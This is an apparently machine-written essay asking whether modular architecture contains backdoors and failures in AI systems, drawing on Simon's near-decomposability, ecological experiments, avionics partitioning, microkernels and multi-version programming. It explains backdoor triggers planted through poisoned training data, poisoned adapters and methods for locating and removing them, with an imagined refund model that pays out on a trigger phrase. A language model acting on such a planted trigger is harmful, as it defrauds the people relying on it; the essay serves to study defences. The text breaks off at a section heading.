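# Does modular architecture contain backdoors and failures in AI systems?

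## What would it mean for a module to contain a backdoor or a failure?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely on their own. Engineers divide cars, power grids and computer programs this way partly because one team can redesign a part without knowing much about the others, and partly because the rest may keep running when one part breaks. Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do something similar when they combine specialised sub-networks, downloadable add-ons and separate programs that pass work to each other. They too hope that damage from a defective or sabotaged part will not spread to the rest of the system. Whether modularity contains the damage depends a good deal on what "contain" means.

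### Modules, interfaces and coupling

A module is a part of a system whose elements interact more with each other than with the rest of the system. An interface is the channel through which one module affects another. Coupling is how strongly a change in one module affects another.

Two modules with the same interface can be weakly coupled for one fault and strongly coupled for another. For example, a kettle and a refrigerator may share a kitchen circuit. The kettle's switch, thermostat and heating element affect each other constantly, while the kettle affects the rest of the kitchen only through its plug. Limescale in the kettle makes no difference to the refrigerator, so the coupling for that fault is close to zero. But a short circuit in the kettle trips the breaker, which cuts power to the refrigerator and spoils the food.

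A designer can divide a system into modules whose inner workings still depend heavily on each other, as the economist Langlois (1999) points out in *Modularity in Technology, Organization, and Society*. He credits the computer scientist David Parnas with the remedy, information hiding, in which each module's interface reveals as little as possible about what goes on inside. Herbert Simon used the term near-decomposability for systems with strong interactions within their parts and weak ones between them.

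The same terms apply to a neural network, which consists of many simple units (neurons) joined by connections. The network learns the strengths of these connections, called weights, during training. In a small network that classifies road signs, for example, one group of neurons might respond to shape and another to colour, with a few connections running from each group to the neurons that choose the answer. The shape group is a module if the connections within it are strong and its connections to other neurons are few or weak. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses roughly this definition. It covers only wiring, and a group wired as a module doesn't necessarily have its own function. In the simple network studied in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), only extreme separation in the wiring produced separate functions.

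### What modern AI systems consist of

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer updates it in two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, each copying information from some tokens' vectors into another token's vector. In the feed-forward step, a small network processes each token's vector separately. Both the heads and the feed-forward layers read from the residual stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

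*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel that does no processing itself but through which all the layers communicate. An attention head can look like a module because it works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have tens of thousands, and two heads can write to separate subspaces without interacting. But whatever a head adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and any later layer can read it.

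Three other constructions matter here because they look more modular than a plain transformer.

A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. A router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026). The model Qwen3 has 128 experts, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 and Kimi-K2 has 384 (*Tying the Loop*, 2026).

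An adapter is a small set of weights that people can share, swap and add to a base model to change its behaviour. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describes the widely used LoRA type. Training keeps the base model's weight matrix W frozen and produces two thin matrices, A and B, so that an input x yields Wx + BAx instead of Wx.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an AI agent as a program that receives information from its surroundings and takes self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. Today an agent is usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, and several agents can divide a job and send each other messages.

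### Four kinds of fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure is a departure from correct service. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it. Many errors never reach a module's interface, because a later step overwrites them or nothing uses the corrupted value. An error that does reach the interface makes the module's output wrong, and that output is an external fault for any module that depends on it.

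AI systems face at least four kinds of fault, and a design that handles one may do nothing for another.

Random errors can occur without an attacker. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) explains that radiation, voltage noise and ageing hardware can all flip bits in memory, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) adds that such flips can alter results without any visible warning. Most of these flips do little harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a small language model, OPT-125M, with random flips at a rate of three per 10,000 bits of its stored weights. The model's text prediction stayed close to normal in most trials but collapsed in 26 (5.2%). Replaying the flips from some of those 26 trials one at a time revealed single bits that could cause the collapse alone.

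An adversarial input makes a model give a wrong output without changing the model itself. The attacker makes a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, chosen to cause the error. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs.

A backdoor is a change to the model itself. An attacker tampers with the training, often by adding doctored examples to the data, so that the model produces an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. In the engineers' terms, a backdoor is a dormant fault, and only the attacker knows what activates it.

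The last kind of fault is a wrong message from another component. The receiving module works as designed, and the user's original input may have been harmless, but an upstream component has passed on a bad result. The same event can therefore count as a backdoor in one module and a wrong message in the next. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), which traces backdoors through speech systems built from several components, found that one previously poisoned component could contaminate an otherwise clean pipeline.

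Whether a failure is an accident or an attack matters for containment. Random errors can occur anywhere, so a design with one rare weak point does well against them on average, but an attacker looks for that weak point.

### Measuring a backdoor and its spread

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives two conditions for an effective backdoor. The tampered model must be about as accurate as an untampered one on clean inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor. It must also produce the attacker's output with high probability on inputs with the trigger. To test the second condition in an image classifier, a tester adds the trigger to images from every class except the attacker's target class. The attack success rate is the percentage of these images that the model assigns to the target class.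 The tester leaves out images from the target class because the model would assign them to it anyway, which would inflate the rate.

Ablation means switching off a component to see what the system loses. If the attack success rate falls to zero when one attention head is off, the backdoor depended on that head. There are several ways to switch a head off, and the choice affects what researchers learn. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) makes the head spread its attention evenly over all the preceding text, so the head still passes information along but can no longer select which information to pass.

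Gain is the largest factor by which a module can scale a change in its input. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that, for any two inputs x and y, the distance between the outputs f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. The gain of a chain of modules is at most the product of their individual gains. Three modules in a row with a gain of 3 each can turn a disturbance of size 1 into one of size 27, while three with a gain of one half each shrink it to an eighth or less.

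Ordinary transformers have no useful limit on gain. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that their attention step has no finite gain unless the size of the inputs is restricted. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse and Hess (2025) trained models under a guaranteed ceiling on gain. With the ceiling below 10, a model of 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy at predicting internet text. To match the 39.4% of a standard model, they had to let the ceiling rise to 10^264. The true gain may be far smaller, but a ceiling that high guarantees nothing in practice. Even a low gain limits only the effect of small changes to the input, and a trigger can be a large change, such as a whole phrase.

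### Localised, isolated, removable

People who say that a module contains a fault may mean any of three things. A fault is localised if its mechanism sits in a small, identifiable part. It is isolated if its effects stay within the part it sits in. It is removable if someone can cut it out with little loss of normal function. An imagined case shows that these are different properties.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to read customers' emails and decide on refunds. Someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model grant a full refund for any email containing the phrase "lavender umbrella".

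Suppose first that the whole mechanism sits in one attention head. The head detects the phrase and adds a signal to the residual stream, later layers read the signal, and the model approves the refund. The backdoor is fully localised, but it is not isolated, because it controls the entire output. It may not be removable either. If the same head also carries order numbers from the email into the reply, switching it off stops the fraud but leaves the model unable to tell orders apart. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of entanglement in a real model, where a backdoor's signal passed through a single token position. Corrupting that position disabled the trigger completely but also impaired the model's other abilities.

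Suppose instead that the backdoor is spread thinly over the weights of every layer, so that no single head matters much, and that those weights also do the model's ordinary work. Nobody can then locate the backdoor or remove it. But the shop has a separate, fixed program that compares each refund with the order record and rejects any that the record does not justify. The trigger still works inside the model, but the wrong decision gets no further than the interface. If we treat the model as the part, the backdoor is isolated but neither localised nor removable. The isolation covers only what the program checks, so if the trigger also made the model insult the customer, the insult would still go out.

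In the last case, the backdoor is still spread over every layer but there is no checking program, so the fault is neither localised nor isolated. Suppose the shop learns the trigger, works out the overall shift in the weights that the backdoor produced, and subtracts it. If that shift overlaps little with the rest of what the model learned, this removes the backdoor and the model still handles refunds well. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) removed backdoors from image models in a similar way and kept 96% of clean accuracy on average. The method required knowing the attack beforehand, which a victim often does not.

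Removing a backdoor can damage a model's other behavior, sometimes in unexpected ways, and the amount of damage varies. In one experiment in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), deleting the direction in a language model's internal activity that carried a backdoor cut the attack success rate but raised harmful responses by 14 points, because the edit also weakened the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A more careful edit reduced the average increase to about 6 points. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes specially designed adapters in which ablating a small set of components stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts. Adapters that spanned several layers could still follow instructions afterwards, though most single-layer ones could not.

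An edit that fixes a fault does not prove that the fault sits where the edit was made. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that such an experiment leaves open whether an edit elsewhere would have worked as well. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, gave an example in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen places were as effective as retraining the full model. Knowing where something is stored also doesn't reliably show where to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers planted made-up facts at known places in a language model and then tried to make the model forget them. Their method for finding the facts picked the right location in 17 of 18 blind pairs, but the place that held a fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 targets, about the same as chance.

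### Why the distinction matters

Each property allows a different shortcut. If faults are localised, an inspector who knows where to look can check one part closely and skim the rest. If they are isolated, an operator can replace a suspect part without re-examining everything that received its output. If they are removable, the owner can repair the model instead of training a new one, which Abdelraheem and colleagues regard as prohibitively expensive for large models.

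An adapter is usually about 1% of the size of its base model, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), and a cloud provider may store hundreds of them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users download adapters and run them right away, that no institution reviews them, and that a hidden backdoor is hard to spot in their weights. If each adapter contained its own faults, a company could test each one once and combine them freely. Otherwise, it has to test every combination it plans to use, and ten adapters make 45 pairs.

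## What does systems theory predict about damage between weakly coupled parts?

Whether a company can test each adapter once and then combine them freely depends on how much a fault in one part affects the others. Herbert Simon's theory, the best known on this question, implies that weakly coupled parts have little effect on each other at first but a larger one eventually. Simon was describing organisations, economies and living things rather than neural networks.

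### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the group he is working on.

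Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either man adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call, which happens in about 44 of every million attempts. Hora needs only ten in a row and gets them nine times out of ten, though he has to do this 111 times per watch. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. A reading guide from MIT credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that this figure is too high by a factor of two. The usual formula for how long it takes to get an unbroken run of successes gives a ratio of about 2,000.

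Simon used the story to explain why complex things in nature tend to consist of smaller stable things. It also illustrates a kind of containment, since an interruption destroys at most one group. But interruptions do damage only during assembly. A bent gear inside one of Hora's finished groups would stop his watch just as it would stop Tempus's. A backdoor in a finished adapter is more like the bent gear than the interruption, because it is a defect in a completed part.

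### Near-decomposability

For finished systems, Simon imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his made-up figures, heat flows between adjoining cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100, and between cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 2, 1 or zero. If the temperatures start out uneven, the temperature within each room will be nearly uniform after several hours, but the rooms will still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

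Simon concludes that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run. In the building example, the aggregate is a room's average temperature. Once the temperature within a room has evened out, the room next door responds to that average, regardless of which cubicle was hot to begin with.

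These conclusions rest on a theorem from Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). It applies to systems whose variables fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and interactions close to zero between groups. Such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one overall system that has a single variable for each subsystem. Ando and Simon wanted to justify economists' common practice of studying one part of an economy and ignoring its weak links to the rest.

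Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later worked out how accurate this approximation is for systems that involve chance. The accuracy depends partly on the largest coupling between any of the groups, so one strong link can make the approximation inaccurate even when the average coupling is weak.

The theorem implies that weak coupling delays the spread of damage but may not prevent it. A hot cubicle hardly affects the next room during the first few hours, so an operator who notices the heat quickly can deal with it in time. But if the heat comes from a heater that nobody switches off, it will eventually warm the next room too.

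The claim that modularity contains damage can also be circular. In *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*, Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015) propose finding a system's modules by looking for the division that best confines disturbances. This is a sensible method, but modules found this way contain disturbances by definition. The claim is a real prediction only if people identify the modules in some other way, such as from a wiring diagram, and then test whether those modules contain damage.

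### A worked example

An example with two modules shows how much protection weak coupling gives. A single number describes each module's deviation from normal. At every step, each module keeps 90% of its own deviation and adds 1% of the other's. This can be written as x(t+1) = A x(t), where x holds the two deviations and the matrix A has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.01 off it.

Suppose a single fault shifts the first module by 1 from its normal state while the second is normal. One step later, the first module's deviation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.01. The second module's deviation grows at first because it gains more from the first module at each step than it loses to its own decay. After t steps it equals (0.91^t − 0.89^t)/2, which peaks at about 0.039 after 9 or 10 steps and then shrinks toward zero.

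Now suppose the fault persists and pushes the first module by 1 at every step. The first module's deviation settles at about 10.1 and the second's at about 1.01. The second module's deviation is still only a tenth of the first's, but it is 26 times as large as its peak after a single shock. The second module also approaches its final level more slowly. After ten steps, it has reached only about 26% of that level, while the first has reached about 65% of its own. An operator who checked the second module at that point would underestimate its eventual deviation by a factor of about four.

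If we raise the coupling from 0.01 to 0.09, the deviations settle at about 52.6 in the first module and 47.4 in the second, so the second is affected nearly as much as the first. The first module's deviation is also about five times as large as before, because the deviation it passes on keeps coming back to it. With a coupling of 0.1 or more, the deviations never settle under a constant push. Networks of agents that pass errors to each other have a similar threshold.

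Whether a coupling counts as weak depends on how quickly the modules recover. If the coupling is again 0.01 but each module keeps 98% of its deviation at every step instead of 90%, the modules settle at about 66.7 and 33.3. In general, the second module's final deviation, as a share of the first's, equals the coupling divided by the fraction of its deviation that a module loses at each step. With a coupling of 0.01, that share is 10% if the modules lose 10% of their deviation per step and 50% if they lose 2%.

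| | Keeps 90%, coupling 0.01 | Keeps 90%, coupling 0.09 | Keeps 98%, coupling 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in second module after one shock of 1 | 0.039 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Steps until that peak | 9 or 10 | 15 | 54 |
| First module under a constant push of 1 | 10.1 | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| Second module under a constant push of 1 | 1.01 | 47.4 | 33.3 |

Slow recovery is a concern for transformers because additions to the residual stream don't fade by themselves. Wrong messages can also spread between modules without getting weaker. A room that warms its neighbour loses the same amount of heat, so the heat is diluted as it spreads, but a module keeps its message after sending it and can send it to any number of other modules.

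### Thresholds, hubs and attackers

In the worked example, doubling the fault doubles its effect everywhere, but many real components don't behave this way. Suppose the second module is an alarm that goes off whenever its deviation passes 0.03. Weak coupling makes the disturbance from the example's single shock 26 times smaller, but it still passes 0.03 at the fifth step, and the alarm sounds as loudly as it would for a real emergency. The same would happen with any threshold below the peak of 0.039.

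This is why a narrow interface can fail to contain a fault. In the refund shop from the previous section, the language model might send the payment system only a yes or a no for each email, which is about as narrow as an interface can be. This limits the kinds of harm possible, because the model can't use the interface to change the customer's address or insult anyone, but a wrong yes still pays out the money.

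Paul Cilliers makes a related criticism in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay. He finds the assumption that complex systems are nearly decomposable "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across the parts are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

Simon mentions some cases that don't fit the theory neatly. He argues that most prices in an economy depend on only a few other prices and on broad averages, but that consumption has strong links to most other parts of the economy, so the theory needs adjusting. He also points out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances. Similarly, a transformer's shared residual stream has strong links to most of its other parts, and its attention heads allow strong, specific interactions over long distances.

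Even when every link is weak and nothing has a threshold, an attacker can do much more damage than a random fault of the same size. Suppose a unit in one module receives signals from 100 units in another, each through a link of strength 0.01. If a random fault throws each of the 100 units off by 1, some upwards and some downwards, most of the deviations cancel out and the receiving unit typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who throws all 100 units off by 1 in the same direction moves it by 1. With 10,000 units and links of the same strength, the random fault moves the receiving unit by about 1 and the attacker moves it by 100. The attacker's advantage grows with the square root of the number of links.

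A designer who measures coupling with random disturbances will get a figure that is about right for accidents but far too low for attacks. The gain, which describes the worst case, is the right measure for attacks, in a mixture of experts as much as in any other network.

### Evidence from ecology

According to *The Importance of Being Modular* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), ecologists began to speculate in the 1970s that modular systems contain disturbances better, but they had no experimental evidence for decades. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz et al., 2017) provided that evidence using springtails, tiny animals that live in soil.

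*Theory of modularity limiting disturbance effects found to be sound using springtails* (Yirka, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers kept springtails in a network of habitat patches, with more links within each group of patches, or module, than between groups. The animals could move freely along the links. Every patch started with the same number of animals, and the researchers let the network settle before they drastically cut the population of a patch and tracked the numbers elsewhere. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the module that contained the disturbed patch.

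The boundary between modules mattered in addition to distance from the damage. In an early account of the work in *Networks on the workbench*, Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2014) compared patches that were the same number of links from the disturbed one. They found fewer animals in patches within its module than in patches outside it, so closeness to the damage could not explain the whole difference.

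In simulations of the same system, more modular networks supported smaller total populations when undisturbed. Even a small local disturbance reversed this, because modularity then protected most of the patches. The 2014 account reported no such reduction in undisturbed networks, so the reduction was either too small to notice in the early comparisons or appears mainly in the model.

Killing springtails is a fairly mild test of containment, because it doesn't introduce anything that can multiply and invade the next patch. *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks* (Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test in the sea. The team set up three networks of three modules each. The nodes were plots of intact seaweed canopy, and the links were corridors where the team had thinned the canopy. In one module of each network, they cleared four plots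 completely so that algal turf, a low mat of algae, could establish itself there and spread along the corridors. The turf mostly invaded other plots in the same module.

That is better evidence for faults that actively spread, and it comes from natural conditions. But the invasion was mostly, not entirely, confined to the damaged module. A marine reserve manager can live with a few invaded plots outside that module, whereas an attacker on an AI system may need only one successful crossing. Neither experiment had an adversary who looked for the most damaging place to strike.

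Links between modules can protect a system from some kinds of damage. In *Habitat connectivity buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations*, Li and colleagues (2023) exposed the same species of springtail to drought and found that better connections between patches protected the populations from extinction. A drought affects every patch, so isolating one would not contain the damage, but animals from the surviving patches can use the links to repopulate the others, which ecologists call a rescue effect. *Exotic Plant Infestation Is Associated with Decreased Modularity*, a study of prairie plants and their pollinators, notes that very isolated modules lose this protection and become more vulnerable to chance events.

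Isolation may also make damage last longer where it starts. *Perturbation Centrality and Turbine* describes a model in which every affected node removes the same amount of disturbance per step, so a disturbance disappears sooner when it reaches more nodes. The researchers therefore expected networks with sharply separated modules to be slow both to spread disturbances and to remove them. This may apply to ordinary noise that a large network can average away, but probably not to backdoors, which don't weaken as they spread.

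### Modularity in living cells

The biologist Hiroaki Kitano has made the most general argument that modularity protects living things. *Cancer as a robust system* (Kitano, 2004) lists modularity as one of four sources of robustness, along with feedback control, redundancy (spare parts that can do the same job) and structural stability. Kitano argues that modularity separates subunits physically or logically, which keeps local disturbances from spreading or growing.

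In *Biological robustness*, a review published the same year, Kitano argues that this protection brings new weaknesses, because a system that becomes more robust against some disturbances must become extremely fragile against others. He gives diabetes, cancer and HIV infection as examples of what happens when something hits one of these weaknesses. His claim is broad, theoretical and hard to test, but it matches the difference between accidents and attacks.

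*Metabolic Robustness and Network Modularity* simulated chemical reaction networks to model a cell's metabolism, and measured how much chemical concentrations changed after a disturbance. More modular networks were more robust to disturbances in concentration that could occur anywhere in the network, but modularity made little difference when disturbances were confined to one module, where one would expect it to help most. This result depends on defining robustness as an average relative change in concentration, but it is a reason not to assume that modularity helps with every kind of fault.

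### The cost of dividing a system too finely

*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) tests whether, if weak coupling helps, a designer should split a system into as many small modules as possible. It simulates firms trying to improve a complicated design made up of yes-or-no decisions, some of which interact. One table shows 18 decisions in three groups of six, which allows 262,144 designs. The simulated designers may not know the true groups, so they can draw module boundaries in the wrong places.

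Designers who lumped too much together improved slowly and tended to get stuck with a mediocre design, but those who split the system too finely did worse. Their boundaries separated decisions that strongly affected each other, so a change that improved one module disrupted its neighbours, whose changes then disrupted the first module again. A little of this disruption helped designers escape mediocre designs, but a lot prevented lasting progress, and in extreme cases the design kept changing without ever improving.

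The simulation measured design quality, not the spread of faults, but the mechanism matters for both. Drawing a boundary between two parts that depend heavily on each other moves the dependence from inside a module, where one team can see it, to an interface between two teams, without weakening it. A designer who adds interfaces to contain damage may therefore create more places where damage can cross.

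Ethiraj and Levinthal illustrate the problem with Intel's Itanium processor, which as many as 500 people worked on at a time. The project's architects divided the chip into modules, and separate groups designed them without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first assembled the modules in 1996, the result was too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers made slight changes to speed up the slowest signals. Many of these changes upset signal timing elsewhere on the chip, so the engineers responsible for other modules had to rework their designs.

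## What makes fault isolation work in engineering?

Itanium's architects divided the chip into modules, but nothing stopped a change to one module from disrupting signals in another. Aircraft engineers use boundaries that faults cannot easily cross, and some operating systems put similar boundaries between programs. These methods suggest what an AI system would need before its parts could contain each other's faults.

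### Fault containment regions

*A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems* (Harper, Alger and Lala, 1991) defines a fault containment region as a group of components that works correctly despite any logical or electrical fault outside it. Conversely, a fault inside the region cannot make hardware outside it fail. This requirement is much stronger than near-decomposability, which lets a persistent fault in one part slowly affect the others. It also covers every possible fault, so the designer doesn't have to predict how a broken component will behave.

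Safety engineers choose these regions early. Kopetz (2004) puts them first in the fault hypothesis, which is the designer's statement of which faults a system must tolerate. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) lists their definitions among the evidence the agency needs to review a crewed spacecraft's electronics. For ordinary computers, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) describe error containment as a primary purpose of enforced modularity. Enforcement is necessary because a boundary that exists only in the design documents doesn't stop a fault, though it helps people organise their work.

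### Partitioning an aircraft computer

Traditionally, each function of an airliner, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle (which controls engine power), has its own computers. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for NASA and the US aviation regulator, explains that faults rarely spread between these functions because they share very little. They do exchange data, but engineers can design each function to detect and tolerate a faulty source.

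This separation is expensive, since a large airliner might need as many as 50 processors for its major functions. It can also make the aircraft harder to control. Engine thrust and the angle of the nose strongly affect each other, but the autothrottle controls one and the autopilot controls the other. Rushby quotes an engineer who says the two systems constantly disturb each other, especially in turbulence. The workarounds left pilots with complicated control modes, and Rushby links confusion about such modes to fatal crashes. Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated designers ran into the same problem when they separated parts that depended heavily on each other.

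Newer aircraft run several functions on one shared computer, which gives faults new ways to spread. A faulty function might monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to that function's equipment. Partitioning uses hardware and software to block these routes. Rushby's "Gold Standard" is that a partitioned computer should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and communication lines.

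Spatial partitioning prevents the software in one partition from changing another's code or private data. The usual tool is a memory management unit, hardware that checks every memory address a program uses against a table. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the table, and the processor keeps ordinary programs out of kernel mode. Rushby reports that the Soviet spacecraft Phobos I was lost because it lacked this protection and data from a keyboard overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

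Temporal partitioning ensures that each partition gets the same service from shared resources regardless of what the others do. For example, the kernel can give each partition a fixed slice of processor time that no other partition can interrupt.

The hardware that enforces isolation can also fail. Rushby warns that if radiation flips one bit in a memory management unit's table, one partition's writes may keep landing in another's memory. He recommends a simpler unit, ideally with fixed values wired into it.

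Partitioning saves developers a lot of checking. Regulators demand more evidence for software whose failure would be more serious. If a minor program could make the autopilot fail, its developers would have to check it as thoroughly as the autopilot. With partitioning, they can check it according to the harm it could do alone. A company that combines adapters would like to reduce its checking in the same way.

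But partitioning doesn't stop bad data from travelling through a permitted channel. Rushby considers a simpler standard, that software in one partition must not affect software in any other, but notes that it only suits functions that never communicate. An autopilot is supposed to respond to its altitude data, so it will also respond to wrong altitude data unless something checks the data first.

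### Operating systems with small cores

The Linux kernel includes device drivers, the file system and network software, about 26 million lines of code in all. A flaw in any of it can give an attacker control of the whole computer. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in the privileged core and runs everything else as separate programs with limited permissions. One microkernel, seL4, has about 9,000 lines, few enough for its developers to prove mathematically that the code is correct.

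In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimated how much this design would help. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated as critical and asked what each would do in a microkernel system with the same features. Two of them classified each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. They had enough information to classify 112.

| Effect of the flaw in a microkernel system | Flaws | Share |
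|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Can only disable one service | 19 | 17% |
| Can still expose or corrupt some data | 43 | 38% |
| Still critical | 5 | 4% |

One of the flaws was in a driver for wireless devices. In Linux, it might let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full powers. In a microkernel system, the attacker would control only the driver, which could do little more than talk to the Wi-Fi software. A flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver was among the five that stayed critical. The driver needed a connection that an attacker could also use to replace the phone's startup software and take control before the kernel started.

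These are estimates for a hypothetical system, and Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. Heiser helped to develop seL4. Biggs and colleagues assume that applications protect themselves from the services they use, for instance by encrypting their files, which most current applications don't do. Even on these favourable assumptions, 38% of the flaws could expose or corrupt data, mostly because the application depends on the service that the attacker has taken over.

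### Four conditions for isolation

Aircraft computers and microkernels suggest four conditions for isolating faults:

1. Something that the faulty part cannot change enforces the interface.
2. The parts share no resource without a guard.
3. The parts' failures have independent causes.
4. A check at the boundary detects bad outputs.

Kernels and memory management units mainly provide the first two. The other two matter when a part sends a plausible but wrong answer through a channel it is allowed to use. A common defence is to build several versions of the part and take a majority vote, which works only if they don't all make the same mistake.

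Suppose three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and the vote is wrong whenever at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Now suppose a tenth of each version's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail. The shared cause alone makes the vote wrong on 0.1% of inputs. The remaining failures, at 0.9% per version, add about 0.02%, for a total of about 0.12%. The vote still fails much less often than a single version, but about four times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

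Adding more versions doesn't solve this. A vote among five independent versions would fail only about 0.001% of the time, but with the shared cause it would still fail about 0.1% of the time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share a flaw, a resource or an input.

### Programs that fail together

By the 1980s, designers were relying on separately written programs to detect errors in each other's output. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs that turned signals red when their outputs differed. Neither system could detect an error that occurred in both programs.

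Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports how often this happens. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it, one that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, they ran all 27 versions on a million random cases.

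The 27 programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults found appeared in more than one program. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others had overlooked one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and a second program to fail 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did.

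Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single problem and used short programs written by students, and their conclusion was cautious. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when the required reliability is extremely high, because joint failures would have to be so rare that no practical amount of testing could measure their rate.

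In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used the same specification and number of tests, and varied the agent, language model and programming language.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
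| Number expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents often failed on the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting mostly removed mistakes that only one program made. At the 95th percentile, where shared mistakes dominated, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419.

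A broader test suggests this pattern isn't specific to one problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the twelve models were small or already old in 2026, but the stronger models' failures overlapped too.

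### How often do language models make the same mistake?

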